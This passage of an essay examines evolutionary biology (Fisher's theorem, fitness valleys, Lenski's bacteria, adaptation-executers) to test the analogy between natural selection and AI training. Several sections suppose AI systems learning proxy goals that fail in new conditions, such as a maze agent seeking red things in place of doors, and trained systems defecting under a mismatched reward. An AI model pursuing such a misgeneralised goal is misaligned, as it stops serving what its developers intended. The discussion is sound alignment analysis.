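Fisher's theorem holds throughout. When half the population cooperates, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring on average and defectors leave 3, so the overall average is 2.25. The variance is 0.5625, so the theorem gives a change of 0.5625/2.25, or +0.25. But in the next generation only a third of the population cooperates, so defectors have fewer cooperators to exploit. A defector's fitness drops to 2.33 and a cooperator's to 1. These drops contribute −0.61, so average fitness falls by 0.36, to 1.89. In *Fitness maximization*, Birch compares this to pushing a population uphill while reshaping the landscape, but warns that even this metaphor may mislead.

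Biologists call selection frequency-dependent when a type's fitness depends on how common it and its rivals are. By contrast, a purely physical environment, such as a cold climate, stays the same however many animals have thick fur. In a model with such an environment, *Maternal-Offspring Interactions* finds that average fitness rises by exactly the amount in Fisher's formula, because the environment doesn't evolve along with the genes.

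Plants provide a natural example of the decline. A field might start out full of low bushes that produce plenty of fruit. A few bushes then evolve trunks, which take a lot of energy to grow but let them shade their neighbours and take the water and nutrients that the weakened neighbours can't use. The tall plants spread until the field has become a wood. Now they mostly shade one another, so the trunks bring little advantage, but each tree still has to spend energy on one, which leaves less for fruit. A plant that went back to being a bush would do even worse, because it would be growing in the shade.

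In other cases the population cycles through the same types. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills competitors, along with an antidote that protects them from it. Making either one uses energy. Once the toxin has killed all the vulnerable bacteria, it is no longer useful, so bacteria that make only the antidote grow faster and take over. With no toxin being made, the antidote is useless too, and bacteria that make neither take over. Toxin-makers can then invade again, because the population has no antidote.

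This cycle shows that selection in these bacteria cannot always increase average fitness, or any other number that depends only on the make-up of the population. Such a number would have to rise at each of the three takeovers, so it would be higher at the end of the cycle than at the start. But the population has the same make-up at both points, so the number must be the same too.

### Organisms that look designed for fitness

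Each organism in the population of defectors maximises its own fitness, given how the others behave, because a lone organism that switched to cooperating would leave no offspring instead of one. Game theorists call this situation a Nash equilibrium, and the trees are in one too. Organisms can therefore look like good maximisers of their own fitness even when the population's average fitness is as low as it could be.

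Behavioural ecologists, who study how animal behaviour evolved, rely on this idea. They ask what an animal would do if it were trying to maximise its inclusive fitness, then check whether real animals do it, usually without knowing which genes are involved. The biologist Alan Grafen named this approach "the phenotypic gambit" (a phenotype is an organism's observable traits). The gambit is a bet that the genetic details won't prevent the best available trait from evolving.

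Sometimes they do prevent it. In regions with malaria, people who have one copy of the sickle-cell allele resist the disease, but people with two copies have a severe anaemia. Suppose a person with one copy has a fitness of 1, a person with none has 0.9, and a person with two has 0.2. Selection then keeps the allele at one in nine copies of the gene, and about 79% of newborns have no copy of the allele, 20% have one and 1% have two. No other frequency of the allele would give the population a higher average fitness, yet four fifths of its members lack the best phenotype. They can't all have it, because children of two carriers often inherit either no copies or two.

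Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, compares an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops before its last one. The sickle-cell balance would be a temporary stop, because if a mutation ever produced malaria resistance without the anaemia, it would spread and move the population on. Hammerstein argues that the final stop is always a Nash equilibrium. But Birch points out that a population reaches it only if the right mutations turn up and the environment stays the same for long enough, and there is no theoretical guarantee of either.

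Grafen has tried to find a firmer link between selection and maximising organisms, in what he calls the Formal Darwinism project. He describes changes in allele frequency with the Price equation, and borrows from economics a way to describe an agent that picks, from a set of options, the one that makes some quantity as large as possible. Here the options are the available phenotypes and the quantity is fitness. His links concern two conditions:

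- There is no scope for selection, which in practice means that no organism is fitter than any other.
- There is no potential for positive selection, which means that no available phenotype would spread if it appeared.

Grafen proved that there is neither scope nor potential for selection if and only if every organism has the best available phenotype. If all organisms fall equally short of the best, there is potential for selection but no scope. If they differ in fitness, each allele's frequency changes by its covariance with fitness. In 2006 he extended the results to animals that affect one another's reproduction, and found that they would appear to maximise inclusive fitness.

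The proofs assume that there is no mutation, that inheritance is fair (which excludes the t haplotype in mice), and that every organism faces the same options with the same consequences. They also assume that fitness doesn't depend on how common each phenotype is. Andy Gardner and John Welch have suggested avoiding this last assumption by treating the population's present make-up as part of each organism's environment. The drawback is that a phenotype can then be the best available in one generation and not in the next.

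Birch's main criticism is that Grafen's conditions don't identify the points where evolution stops. The sickle-cell balance is stable but fails the conditions, because people at that balance differ in fitness. A population made up entirely of carriers meets both conditions, since everyone has a fitness of 1. Yet with random mating, a quarter of their children would have no copies and a quarter would have two, and with the numbers above, average fitness would drop to 0.775 in one generation. Grafen raised such cases himself, and conceded that the way his links still hold in them seems "to contain an element of evasion". In his later paper Birch is more sympathetic, and suggests that Grafen has defined an unusual kind of equilibrium at which organisms are optimal. How often populations reach it remains an open question. The links hold even at every stage of a cycle that never settles, like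 that of the toxic bacteria.

Gardner (2019), in *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, thinks this sort of criticism misses the theory's purpose. We can't say that a trait has an optimum without specifying an agent and a goal, and he takes Fisher's theorem to identify the agent as the individual organism and the goal as its fitness, or its inclusive fitness if relatives interact. This can be useful even if no trait reaches its optimum, just as biologists accept population models that allow fractional numbers of rabbits. According to Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, Okasha responded that Gardner had read his own agenda into Fisher.

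Gardner is right that a false assumption can generate good predictions, and Birch agrees that the gambit has been a rich source of hypotheses. But the argument from evolution needs more than a source of hypotheses, because it treats the selection of humans for fitness as a historical fact we can learn from. Birch's own proposal is more helpful here. He accepts that some traits come close to the best available, and suggests working backwards from them to the conditions that must have held, then testing whether those conditions did hold. By that standard, our taste for sugar may well have been close to ideal for our ancestors, but showing this requires evidence about sugar and our ancestors, which a theorem can't provide.

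### Whether fitness was the target

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objects to an earlier step in the argument from evolution. He thinks fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and isn't itself what selection favours. His example is a breeder who likes pale moths. A single gene has a light allele with a frequency of 0.6 and a dark allele with a frequency of 0.4, so among 100 moths, 36 have two light alleles, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark ones. The breeder finds all 36 moths in the first group pale enough to breed, along with three quarters of the mixed moths (36) and half of those with two dark alleles (8). Each moth chosen contributes 100 eggs or sperm.

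| | Light allele | Dark allele |
|---|---|---|
| Copies before breeding | 120 | 80 |
| Copies passed on | 5,400 | 2,600 |
| Fitness (copies passed on per copy) | 45 | 32.5 |
| Frequency before | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Frequency after | 0.675 | 0.325 |

In Sotala's example, a breeder prefers pale moths, so the light allele has the higher fitness, and the moths' average fitness rises as it spreads. But the breeder is optimising the moths for paleness, and it would be strange to say that the goal was fitness. The fitness values reflect how strong the breeder's preference is. Sotala then replaces the breeder with hungry birds. The arithmetic is identical, so he thinks we should describe the result in the same way, as selection for a colour that suits the surroundings.

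The colour that suits the surroundings can also change. When soot blackened parts of England during the Industrial Revolution, dark peppered moths became better camouflaged than pale ones and spread. The pale ones came back when the air got cleaner. Sotala concludes that evolution selected humans for a varied and shifting collection of traits, including a desire for children, and that people largely still have the desires it selected for. An AI trained on one constant criterion might then keep to it more reliably than humans have kept to anything evolution selected for. He accepts the weak version of the argument from evolution and rejects the strong one.

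The AI researcher Leo Gao, who posts as leogao, replied that cause and effect run differently for the breeder and the birds. A breeder can pick a colour at random and then make moths of that colour have more offspring. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive and reproduce, and the colour of the population follows. If pale moths spread whenever paleness helps them survive, and dark moths spread whenever darkness does, then survival and reproduction are closer to what selection is for than either colour is. This is a good answer to Simplicia's complaint, in Davis's dialogue, that one might as well say a dairy farmer breeds cows for fitness. The farmer would keep choosing cows that gave more milk even if milk had no other use to the cow, whereas natural selection stops favouring a colour as soon as it stops helping the moths.

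Gao also doubts that a shifting target distinguishes evolution from AI training. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, improved by playing against versions of itself. A trick might win games early in training, then stop working once the opponents had learned to counter it. Sotala answers that the program was still rewarded for winning throughout, whereas the bacteria were selected first for making a toxin and then for not making it, as if AlphaGo had been rewarded for winning and later for losing. Gao replies that a winning position looks very different against different opponents, much as surviving looks different among different dangers.

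Gao's argument is stronger on this point, since making a toxin is a tactic, like a move in Go, and leaving descendants corresponds to winning. But Sotala's objection does show a difference between kinds of training. When developers train a network to predict the next word in a fixed body of text, the same network would get the same loss on the same passage at any stage. Fitness, however, depends on the rest of the population. The same defector leaves nearly five offspring among cooperators and only one among other defectors. Natural selection is therefore more like training in which AI systems compete with one another than like training on fixed text, and anyone who argues from evolution should say which kind of training they mean.

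### Evolution as an agent

Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) separates two easily confused ways that biologists talk about evolution. Sometimes they talk as if an organism were an agent, as when they say that a cactus grows spines to protect itself. At other times they talk as if natural selection were the agent, choosing the best traits and discarding the rest. Okasha thinks that describing organisms as agents is often justified, but that describing selection as one often leads to confusion.

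Okasha thinks an organism counts as agent-like only if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its own fitness. Many flowering plants don't meet this condition. Their mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own genes, usually pass to the next generation through seeds and not through pollen. In some plants, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen, which helps those genes spread but isn't plausibly a goal of the plant. Wilson, reviewing *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, replies that unity of purpose comes in degrees, and that we still treat people as agents when their desires conflict.

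Even a perfectly unified organism would be an agent only in a weak sense. In *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, an episode of the podcast Big Biology, Okasha defines an intentional agent as one that deliberates and acts to achieve a goal that it represents in its mind. A cactus doesn't do this, and he thinks most evolutionary talk about agents is metaphorical, like the remark that a suitcase doesn't want to close. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, argue that the metaphor remains useful because an explanation in terms of goals can be shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest hypotheses. The claim that a human body looks designed for inclusive fitness is therefore about the history of its traits and doesn't establish what the person wants.

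Treating selection as the agent is much harder to defend. Veit notes that Darwin felt uneasy about his own descriptions of nature as something like an agent, and judges the habit more harmful than useful, though the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended it. *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of Okasha's book, argues that selection moves a population uphill, towards higher average fitness, only under particular conditions, and even then seldom by the steepest route. We therefore shouldn't liken it to choosing the means to an end. Selection can also turn a population of cooperators into defectors, which an agent that wanted high average fitness wouldn't do. The process requires only that some organisms leave more offspring than others, and nothing in it could represent a goal.

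Evolution had no intended goal, so it has no counterpart to the gap between what AI developers intend and what they reward. Writers on AI sometimes say that evolution failed to align humans with inclusive fitness. This is harmless as shorthand for the fact that people don't want what selection favoured, but taken literally it treats evolution as an agent whose plan went wrong.

Suppose a developer wants AI systems that work well together, and trains them on the game of cooperators and defectors, rewarding each system for its own payoff. Training will favour defectors, and the average payoff will fall from 3 to 1. The developer has made a mistake, because the reward didn't match the goal. The same decline among wild animals would not be a mistake, because nobody intended them to cooperate.

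The developer can also correct the mistake by giving each system the combined payoff of its pair. Two cooperators then get 6 each, a mixed pair get 5 each and two defectors get 2 each. A cooperator's expected payoff is 5 + p and a defector's is 2 + 3p, so cooperators do better at every value of p and training favours them. Nobody revised the criterion during human evolution, so human evolution is no evidence of how often developers will notice such a mistake in time.

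## Search by small steps without foresight

Natural selection can build an eye without having a goal, because each round of its search starts from the survivors of the last. This matters for the argument from evolution because a process that responds only to present conditions may produce goals that suit only those conditions. Gradient descent may have the same limitation.

### One cycle of evolution

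A cycle starts with a mutation, such as a one-letter mistake when a cell copies its DNA. Biologists call mutations undirected, meaning that a mutation doesn't become more likely because it would be useful. Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested this in 1943. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed each one to a virus that kills them. Most cultures had few survivors, and some had a great many. If contact with the virus had made some bacteria resistant, the numbers should have been similar in every culture. The uneven numbers are what we would expect if resistance arose by chance before the virus arrived, sometimes so early that the first resistant cell already had many descendants. Some biologists have argued that microorganisms under stress are an exception, but this remains controversial.

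Next, the carrier of the mutation lives in a particular place, among particular rivals, and the mutation helps it, harms it or makes no difference. The allele then becomes more or less common, depending on how many offspring its carriers leave. The next cycle starts from the resulting population. Nothing in the cycle depends on what the climate will be like in a hundred generations, or on what the mutation might become useful for later.

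### Most useful mutations disappear

Biologists write a mutation's advantage as s, so s = 0.01 means that carriers leave 1% more offspring on average. Haldane's result, that such a mutation has only about a 2% chance of escaping early extinction, comes from a general approximation:

P ≈ 2s

Here P is the chance that the descendants of a single new copy never die out. To derive it, suppose the population is very large and the number of copies that each copy leaves follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent chance events, with an average of 1 + s. Each new copy has the same chance P of founding a lasting line. The original copy fails only if every one of its descendants' lines fails, so

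1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)

When s is small, the solution is close to 2s. With s = 0.01, the mutation has a 36% chance of leaving no copies in the next generation, barely below the 37% for a mutation with no effect.

Viljoen, de Villiers and colleagues (2019), in *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, checked the approximation on a simulated population of 250,000. For each value of s, they introduced a single copy of the mutation 200,000 times and followed it until it disappeared or spread to everyone. The results matched 2s when s was small and fell below it when s was larger. The chance of spreading to everyone also depends on how unevenly individuals reproduce. A teaching note, *couple of notes on fixation prob. of beneficial allele* (2013), gives it as roughly 2s/V, where V is the variance in the number of offspring. V is about 1 in Haldane's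 case. In a species where a few males father most of the young, V might be 4, and a mutation with a 1% advantage would have a 0.5% chance.

By Haldane's figure, a mutation with a 1% advantage has to arise about 50 times, on average, before one copy becomes established. Spreading through a population of N then takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where s is the advantage (Krug, 2018, *Population Genetics and Evolution*). If a population has 10,000 members and one birth in a million carries a particular useful mutation, the mutation arises about once every 100 generations. The first successful copy therefore takes about 5,000 generations to appear and another 1,800 or so to spread. At 25 years per generation, one small improvement takes about 170,000 years. In a population of a million, the wait for a successful copy is only about 50 generations, but spreading takes about 2,800.

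When two useful mutations arise in different individuals in a large population that reproduces without sex, no descendant can inherit both, so the two lines compete and at most one takes over. Biologists call this clonal interference. *Clonal Interference, Multiple Mutations, and Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* (2008) explains that mutations with small benefits are more likely to be lost this way than mutations with large ones. Sex reduces this interference, because a child can inherit one mutation from each parent.

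### Fitness valleys

Selection spreads a mutation only if it immediately raises fitness. Suppose organisms have a fitness of 1 with neither of two mutations, 0.99 with either one alone, and 1.05 with both. Carriers of the first mutation to arise leave fewer offspring than the rest of the population, so selection usually removes it before the second appears, even though the two together would raise fitness. Biologists call the less fit intermediate types a fitness valley.

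In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues measured how much the need for each mutation to help immediately restricts the evolution of one bacterial gene. The gene codes for an enzyme that destroys penicillin and similar antibiotics. Five mutations in it together make bacteria about 100,000 times more resistant to one of these drugs, cefotaxime, and they can occur in 120 orders. The researchers built all 32 combinations of the mutations and measured how resistant each one made bacteria to cefotaxime.

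In 102 of the 120 orders, at least one step failed to increase resistance, so selection for resistance would not take a population along that route. In the other 18, every step increased resistance, but those orders were not equally likely. Under the more realistic of the two models, evolution would follow one of just two orders half the time.

Two of the mutations, G238S and M182T, show why order matters. G238S makes the enzyme much better at breaking down cefotaxime but less stable. M182T makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active. M182T brings no benefit in the original enzyme, but after G238S it raises the concentration of cefotaxime the bacteria can withstand from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre.

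Although 102 routes were closed, Weinreich and colleagues found that every combination except the best one had at least one available mutation that increased resistance, so bacteria would not get stuck partway. They considered only these five mutations and selection by one drug, while real bacteria encounter several antibiotics and can pick up genes from other bacteria.

Populations of other species can get stuck. Krug describes measurements on a mould, *Aspergillus niger*, with different combinations of eight harmful mutations. Several combinations were local peaks, meaning each was fitter than every combination one mutation away. A population on a lower peak can't reach a higher one through a series of single mutations that each increase fitness.

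### How the past limits the next step

The biologist Richard Lenski started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in 1988, and his successors still maintain them. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh broth. Every 500 generations, they freeze samples, which they can later revive. Lenski estimated that each population produced hundreds of millions of mutations in its first 20,000 generations, but only 10 to 20 beneficial ones spread to every member.

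The broth contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about eleven times as much citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. A cell that could use the citrate would have a large food supply to itself. None did until about generation 31,500, when bacteria in one population began to grow on it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that after 30 years this had still happened in only one of the twelve populations.

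In 2008, Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague investigated the delay by reviving frozen bacteria from different stages of that population's history and letting them evolve again. Some of the later bacteria were more likely than their ancestors to evolve citrate use, so earlier mutations must have made this ability easier to evolve. The researchers concluded that "small happenstances of history may lead populations along different evolutionary paths", as quoted in National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*.

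*Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies one of the helpful earlier mutations. It improved growth on acetate, another food source, and first became common for reasons unrelated to citrate use. It later helped the first, weak citrate users survive. Once their descendants became good at using citrate, the mutation became harmful, and new mutations with the opposite effect arose in the same gene and spread.

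The citrate result is better evidence that evolution depends on history than that fitness valleys block it, because the early mutation did no harm when it appeared. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* uses "contingency" in this sense, to describe mutations whose benefit depends heavily on which mutations a population already has.

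Animal bodies show the effects of a much longer history. The recurrent laryngeal nerve controls most of the muscles of the voice box. On the left side of the human body, it runs from the brain down into the chest, passes under the aorta (the main artery from the heart) and returns to the throat. A giraffe's nerve takes the same route and is several metres long, even though the voice box is close to the brain.

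In fish, the corresponding nerve takes a short path from the brain to the gills, passing behind an artery. As the descendants of early fish evolved necks and their hearts moved further from their heads, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each slight increase in length did little harm, and the nerve kept working throughout. An embryo would have to grow the nerve on the other side of the artery to shorten the route, and there may be no series of small, useful changes that leads to this.

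A direct route can work, since the right-hand nerve runs straight to the voice box in fewer than about one person in a hundred. This happens only because the artery it normally loops under has developed in a different place. The usual route isn't completely wasteful, because the nerve also has branches to the windpipe and gullet. Still, an engineer free to start again would be unlikely to choose the usual one for a giraffe.

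### How populations cross valleys

Evolution can sometimes cross a valley, because in a small population a harmful mutation can spread to everyone by luck. Krug gives a formula for the probability of this, and the table shows its values for a single copy of a mutation that reduces fitness by 1%.

| Population size | Chance that the mutation spreads to everyone |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 171 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 2.3 million |
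| 10,000 | Effectively zero |

In a population of 100, a mutation with no effect has a 1 in 100 chance of spreading to every member, and a slightly harmful one can have more than half that chance. A small population can therefore drift into a fitness valley and then climb out on the other side.

Large populations can cross a valley without drifting into it as a whole, a process biologists call stochastic tunnelling. Suppose mutations A and B each arise once in ten million births in an asexual population of a billion. Both would arise in the same birth only about once in 100,000 generations. But selection takes time to remove harmful mutations, so at any moment about 20,000 individuals carry just one of the two. One of these gives birth to an individual with both about once every 500 generations. Because that individual has a 5% advantage, its line has about a 10% chance of lasting, so the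 population crosses the valley roughly once every 5,000 generations.

Recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, can either help or hinder the crossing of a valley. It can bring the two mutations together when a carrier of A mates with a carrier of B. But it also breaks up combinations of genes, as in Moran's model, and this puts many offspring back in the valley.

A change in the environment can remove the valley. If A improves survival in droughts, it may spread during a dry century. When the rain returns, A becomes slightly harmful, but the population already has it, so only B still has to arise.

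A population can also go around some fitness valleys. Weinreich and colleagues looked only at direct paths, on which each mutation occurs once and stays. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* examines four positions in a protein, with all twenty amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) possible at each. A population could sometimes avoid a valley by taking an indirect path, for example by gaining a mutation and losing it later. Even so, it would probably follow one of only a few of the open paths.

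Lenski's bacteria are also a reason not to exaggerate the limits of this kind of search. By generation 20,000, they grew about 70% faster than their ancestors. Their fitness was still rising after 60,000 generations in the same broth, though more and more slowly, and the best-fitting curve has no upper limit.

### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent also moves by small steps from its current position, but it calculates each step instead of relying on a chance mutation. Under the rule given earlier, each parameter moves downhill by the step size times the slope of the loss in that parameter's direction. Suppose a model has two parameters, x and y, and its loss is x² + 10y². At x = 3 and y = 1, the loss is 19 and the slopes are 6 for x and 20 for y. With a step size of 0.01, the rule lowers x by 0.06 and y by 0.2, and the loss falls to about 15. Both parameters change at once, and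 the one with the steeper slope changes more.

A large model may have a billion parameters. Backpropagation finds all the slopes together by working backwards through the network's arithmetic, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. Measuring the slopes by trial and error would require nudging each parameter separately and running the network a billion times.

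Some developers train networks by random trials. In evolution strategies, a computer makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores each one, and moves the parameters towards the alterations that scored well. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a simpler method, in which the computer changes every parameter by a small random amount at each step. In the strictest version, it keeps the new network only if the loss has not risen. They proved that when the changes are very small, the average result of many runs follows the gradient. They also trained a network of 90 parameters to reproduce a sine curve. Individual runs strayed from the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it.

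Their formulas also imply that, for very small changes of the same length in a network with n parameters, a step of gradient descent lowers the loss √(2πn) times as much as the average random trial. That is about 24 times as much for their network of 90 parameters, and about 79,000 times as much for a network with a billion. A large population of organisms makes up some of the difference by carrying out many trials at once.

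| | Natural selection | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of changes | Undirected mutations | A direction calculated from the loss |
| Basis for each step | Offspring left in present conditions | Loss or reward on the present training cases |
| What changes | How common alleles are in a population | All the parameters of one network |
| Useful changes in different places | May compete with each other | Happen together in one step |
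| Effect of chance | Removes most useful mutations and lets some harmful ones spread | Varies the direction from step to step |

The last row reflects that developers rarely use all their data for each step. They calculate the slopes on a small random batch of examples, so each step follows only an estimate of the true gradient. Machine learning researchers call this stochastic gradient descent.

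Gradient descent can get stuck too, at a point where every small change would increase the loss. This may be uncommon in a network with a billion parameters, because the loss has to rise in every direction. The randomness of the batches can also move a network out of a shallow dip. But the rule has no way to raise the loss now in order to reach a much lower one later.

### Whether the two processes are equivalent

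Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection and stochastic gradient descent are mathematically equivalent under certain conditions. His simplest proof relies on six conditions, and he says that none of them is wholly true of real evolution.

| Condition | In nature |
|---|---|
| A fixed rule assigns each genome a fitness score | Fitness varies with the climate, rivals and the rest of the population |
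| The genome is a list of continuous numbers, and its length never changes | DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and its length can change |
| Mutations in every direction are equally likely | Some mutations are much more common than others |
| Mutations are vanishingly small | A single mutation can disable a protein or duplicate a gene |
| One parent has two offspring, a perfect copy and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent | Populations are large, and many mutations spread at once |
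| Genes never mix between lines | Many species reproduce sexually, and bacteria exchange genes |

Sourbut also assumes that the fitter of the two offspring is more likely to become the next parent. In the proof, the genome can be pictured as a point and a mutation as a small arrow from it. For every arrow, the opposite one is equally likely. If one points uphill, towards higher fitness, the other points downhill, and selection more often keeps the uphill one. Each arrow also has a sideways part, which doesn't affect fitness when mutations are tiny. Every arrow that leans to one side has an equally likely counterpart that leans to the other, so the sideways parts cancel out on average. The average step is therefore straight uphill, in the direction of the gradient.

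The last two conditions are unnecessary if genes mix throughout the population, so that every mutation eventually either spreads to everyone or disappears. Tiny mutations don't affect one another's fitness, so each is still more likely to spread the more closely it points uphill. This second version covers large sexual populations, but not those that split into separate species.

If some mutations are more common than others, the search still tends uphill, but with a bias towards the common ones. It is more serious if the fitness score is not fixed, because the population then has no single landscape to climb. For such cases, which include the cooperators and defectors, Sourbut also prefers to compare evolution with AI systems that train against one another.

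The blogger nostalgebraist objected that even the idealised model isn't equivalent to stochastic gradient descent. The randomness in real training comes from the choice of examples, so it has a pattern. Suppose some examples push two parameters up together, others push both down together, and the pushes cancel out over the whole data set. Training on random batches will then move the two parameters up and down together, whereas in Sourbut's model they would drift independently. Sourbut replied that he could reproduce the pattern by adding good and bad years to the model, but he agreed that he hadn't shown the randomness to be equivalent. He proved only that the average step points in the same direction in both.

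Nostalgebraist also pointed out that this result is almost inevitable. If mutations favour no direction and are too small to detect any curvature, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another. The same would be true of almost any search that compares a system only with its near neighbours. So the proof supports the argument from evolution to the extent that the argument depends on both processes being local. It doesn't show that the two processes tend to produce the same kinds of goals. Sourbut himself expects direct evidence about AI to usually outweigh specific predictions from the analogy.

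### Goals that work for now

Locality matters for the goals that AI training and evolution produce. When an AI trains in mazes with only red doors, the gradient depends on those mazes alone, so the blue doors it will meet later can't affect whether it learns to seek doors or red things. Likewise, ice cream couldn't affect whether an allele for a sweet tooth spread among our ancestors. Both processes can therefore settle on a goal that works only in the conditions that shaped it, or on one that keeps working in new conditions. We can't infer from locality how often each will happen, so it supports the weak version of the argument from evolution but not the strong one.

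The efficiency of gradient descent helps when a bad goal causes errors during training. If the developers add mazes with blue doors, the red-seeker starts to miss rewards, and training can adjust all its parameters in response without waiting for a rare mutation. The AI still has to reach a blue door sometimes, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only actions that the system takes. If every door in training is red, greater efficiency only makes the AI good at those mazes sooner.

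Someone has to think of adding the blue doors. Developers can do so because they choose the training data and test the result, and AI systems that help to design their successors may be able to do so too. Nobody could have prepared our ancestors for ice cream by giving it to them 50,000 years early and breeding from those who ate it in moderation. But developers can prepare a system only for the changes they imagine, and one who remembers to vary the colour of the doors may still leave them all the same shape.

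## Why selecting for a result does not produce a wish for it

Evolution favoured a taste for sugar because it led our ancestors to nourishing food, but someone who buys an ice cream wants the ice cream. Natural selection could in principle have produced people who wanted only to spread their genes and chose their food, friends and partners to that end. It didn't, for several reasons, and not all of them apply to AI.

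### Executing adaptations

An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped an organism's ancestors reproduce. An adaptation-executer, which only acts on these traits, behaves just like a fitness-maximiser as long as conditions resemble the ancestral environment.

LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* suggests a way to test whether our sense of taste aims at fitness. If it did, people who eat too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant. If it is instead an adaptation to a time when calories were scarce, they will go on liking cheeseburgers.

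In *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky distinguishes the cause of a taste for sugar from its physical form and its consequences, which we tend to confuse when we talk about what the taste is "for". The taste evolved because, over a long history, people who liked sweet fruit had more children. Physically, it consists of sensors on the tongue connected to brain circuits that make a person want more of what they have just eaten. Today it may lead someone to eat too much chocolate, put on weight and have fewer children. Only the sensors and circuits are part of the person, and they work the same way whether sugar is scarce or cheap.

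A chess program wins games by executing instructions, but organisms don't maximise fitness by executing adaptations in the same way. The program estimates its chances of winning from each position and picks its move accordingly. A sweet tooth makes people want dessert without any similar estimate of how many descendants eating it will bring.

Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, warn against treating the "goal" of evolution as the organism's own goal. They criticise biologists who try to explain people's behaviour by showing how it raises fitness today. Their counterexample is the Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements that raised unrelated children together in small groups. These children grew up with no sexual interest in one another, although they would have been suitable partners. A biologist who assumed that people maximise fitness would look for an advantage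 in avoiding such partners, and with enough ingenuity could always suggest one. Tooby and Cosmides think no such advantage is needed to explain this. Among our ancestors, children who grew up together were often siblings, so a mechanism that dulled attraction between childhood companions reduced inbreeding. The mechanism had the same effect on the kibbutz children, even though they were unrelated.

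Tooby and Cosmides also define the ancestral environment separately for each adaptation, as a statistical summary of the conditions that affected it while selection shaped it, weighted by how common they were and how much they mattered to fitness, rather than as a place or a period. The ancestral environment of the eye therefore differs from that of language. This matters for the argument from evolution because the modern world is new for some adaptations and not for others. Light behaves as it always has, so our eyes still work well, but the food supply has changed enormously.

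Adaptation-executers can still be very flexible. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* points out that its author evolved to feel hunger, but worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating some Swiss cheese. He also admits that he wants children, which is a difficulty for his argument that people don't care about fitness. But he wants them because he likes children and feels some vague moral obligation, and he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. His wish for children is therefore another drive, though it may track fitness more closely than lust does.

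### A sweet tooth in two environments

Two different drives can be equally successful in one environment but not in another. For example, suppose an animal eats one kind of food each day. Leaves and unripe figs are always available, ripe figs are available on half of all days, and ice cream doesn't exist yet.

| Food | Sweetness | Nutrition |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 1 | 2 |
| Unripe figs | 3 | 4 |
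| Ripe figs | 7 | 8 |
| Ice cream | 10 | 3 |

Some of the animals inherit a drive to eat the sweetest food they can find, and others a drive to eat the most nutritious. Both types eat ripe figs when they can and unripe figs otherwise, so both get an average nutrition of 6. If an animal leaves one surviving offspring for every three points of average nutrition, animals of both types leave two each. Selection favours neither drive, so only luck can make one more common.

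Now suppose ice cream becomes available every day. The sweetness-seekers eat nothing else, so their nutrition falls to 3 and they leave one offspring each. The nutrition-seekers keep eating figs and leave two each. If the types start equally common, sweetness-seekers make up a third of the population after one generation and 3% after five.

Selection does correct the drive in this example, but only after ice cream becomes available, and only because some animals still seek nutrition. If those animals had already died out by chance, selection could not correct the drive until a suitable mutation appeared.

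Nutrition is itself only a proxy for fitness. An animal that cared only about nutrition would keep eating through the mating season and leave no offspring.

### Why ancestral brains did not aim at fitness

Selection depends on what an animal does, not why it does it. If a wish to spread one's genes had led our ancestors to behave exactly as their ordinary drives did, it would have brought them just as many descendants. This explains why selection didn't particularly favour such a wish, but not why the wish is so rare. For that we need reasons why it would have been hard to evolve, or would have produced fewer descendants than ordinary drives.

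One reason is that our ancestors had no concept of fitness. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans couldn't have inferred from anything they saw or heard that DNA exists, or how their actions affected the spread of their genes. A desire for sweetness can rely on a signal from the tongue, but a desire to spread one's genes would have required the genome to build a model of heredity into the brain. Selection would have had to assemble that model in small steps, and the first crude pieces might not have helped anyone.

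Reasoning about descendants would also have been slow and taken a lot of effort. Hubinger and colleagues describe a world where humans care only about fitness. A child there, deciding whether to avoid stubbing its toe, would have to realise that an injury might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain makes this calculation unnecessary. They call the use of such proxies a form of pre-computation, because selection has in effect already found what usually helps. A brain with good proxies can put its effort into finding food without first working out why food is worth finding.

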